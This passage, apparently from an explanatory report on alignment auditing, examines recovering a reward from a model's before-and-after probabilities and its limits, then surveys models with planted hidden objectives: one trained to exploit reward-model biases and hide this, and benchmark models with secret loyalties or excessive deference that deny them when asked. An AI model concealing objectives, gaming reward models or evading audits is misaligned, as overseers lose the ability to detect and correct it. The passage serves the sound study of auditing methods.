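| Classification accuracy | The scores separate two groups of texts | Whether they do so for the reasons that mattered in training |
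| Retraining test | The recovered reward leads to similar behaviour on the prompts tried, by the measure used | Behaviour on other prompts, and whether the original run used this reward |
| Prediction on new kinds of prompt | The description holds beyond the data used to fit it | Whether a reward caused the change, and whether the model has a goal |

Comparing the recovered reward with a known reward is the most direct way to check claims about training. But good agreement in a controlled experiment carries over to a released model only if that model was trained in a similar way.

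After an unfinished run, the retraining test can even favour the wrong reward, because training to the optimum on the reward the developer used doesn't reproduce the after model. In the parcel example, training the before model to the optimum on the reward recovered from the unfinished run gives probabilities of 0.358, 0.632 and 0.010, the same as the after model's. Training it to the optimum on the reward model's real scores raises the question's probability to 0.108, which doesn't match the after model.

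Passing the retraining test is also evidence only about the prompts tested. The optimal policy is calculated separately for each prompt, so a match on one doesn't imply a match on another. For example, one reward might penalise insults, while a second does the same but also gives a point for recommending the developer's own products when a user asks what to buy. If the test prompts are chosen to provoke insults and include no shopping questions, both rewards have the same optimal policy on them. An auditor could then recover the first reward, pass the test and miss the incentive to recommend the developer's products.

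If 1,000 prompts chosen at random from one source reveal no difference between the retrained model and the after model, we can be 95% confident that the two differ on less than about 0.3% of prompts from that source. This limit doesn't apply to prompts from other sources. On those, the retrained model's behaviour depends partly on how its training generalises, which the recovered reward doesn't determine.

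### Models with a planted objective

The most decisive experiment would ask auditors to recover a reward from a model whose developers know its hidden objective, without telling the auditors what to look for. Such models already exist. In 2025 Anthropic described an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit systematic biases in RLHF reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

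Anthropic later built a public version from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. Anthropic reports that tests outside the training distribution show that this model has internalised the objective of pleasing reward models, and that it hides this objective from automated attempts to expose it. Tests on new situations provide evidence about what the model learned, not only about what its developers trained it to do.

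*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that Anthropic developed in 2025 to automate the search. In tests on models with planted problems, the agents uncovered a hidden goal, built evaluations of particular behaviours and found other concerning behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, which it doesn't admit to when asked directly. The behaviours include excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Anthropic said when announcing the benchmark that the lack of a standard testbed had held back research into which auditing tools work.

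Reward recovery could be one of those tools. A single arXiv query found no study that had tried it on a model with a planted objective, but such a study may still exist. Auditors could try it on the public Llama model, which has a natural before model, because they can obtain the probabilities that both models give to any response.

Such a test could distinguish between interpretations of a recovered reward that ordinary experiments cannot. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training on demonstrations and others by training on synthetic documents. If a model learned its behaviour purely by imitating such text, there was no training reward to recover, but the log-ratio would still define a reward. If that reward identified the planted behaviour and predicted it on new prompts, it would be a good description of the change, and perhaps of the model's objective, even though it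 was never used in training.

The test would need controls to be convincing. Auditors should also examine models with no planted behaviour, because a method that finds a suspicious reward in every model can't identify the ones that were altered. They should commit to a prediction before they learn the answer. A second group should look for the objective by reading and comparing the same responses without the recovered reward, to show whether the reward helps auditors find it.

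Concealment makes the task harder. If a model shows its planted behaviour only in certain situations, its responses to ordinary prompts will differ little from those it gave before the behaviour was planted, and the recovered reward will mostly describe harmless changes in style. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the most effective tools used other models to generate diverse prompts, which suggests that much of the work is finding situations that trigger the behaviour. Reward recovery doesn't find those situations by itself.

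A recovered reward may have an advantage over sampling when an auditor has a specific suspicion to test. Suppose training raises the probability that a model admits a secret loyalty from one in a billion to one in a million. An auditor who samples text would almost certainly never see the admission, but one who writes it out and computes its probability under both models would find that training had made it 1,000 times as likely. Training a model not to confess could remove this clue by making admissions less likely, but the recovered reward might then strongly favour denials, which would be another clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found that better adversarial training of this kind made their models harder to audit, and that models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit than those trained on synthetic documents.
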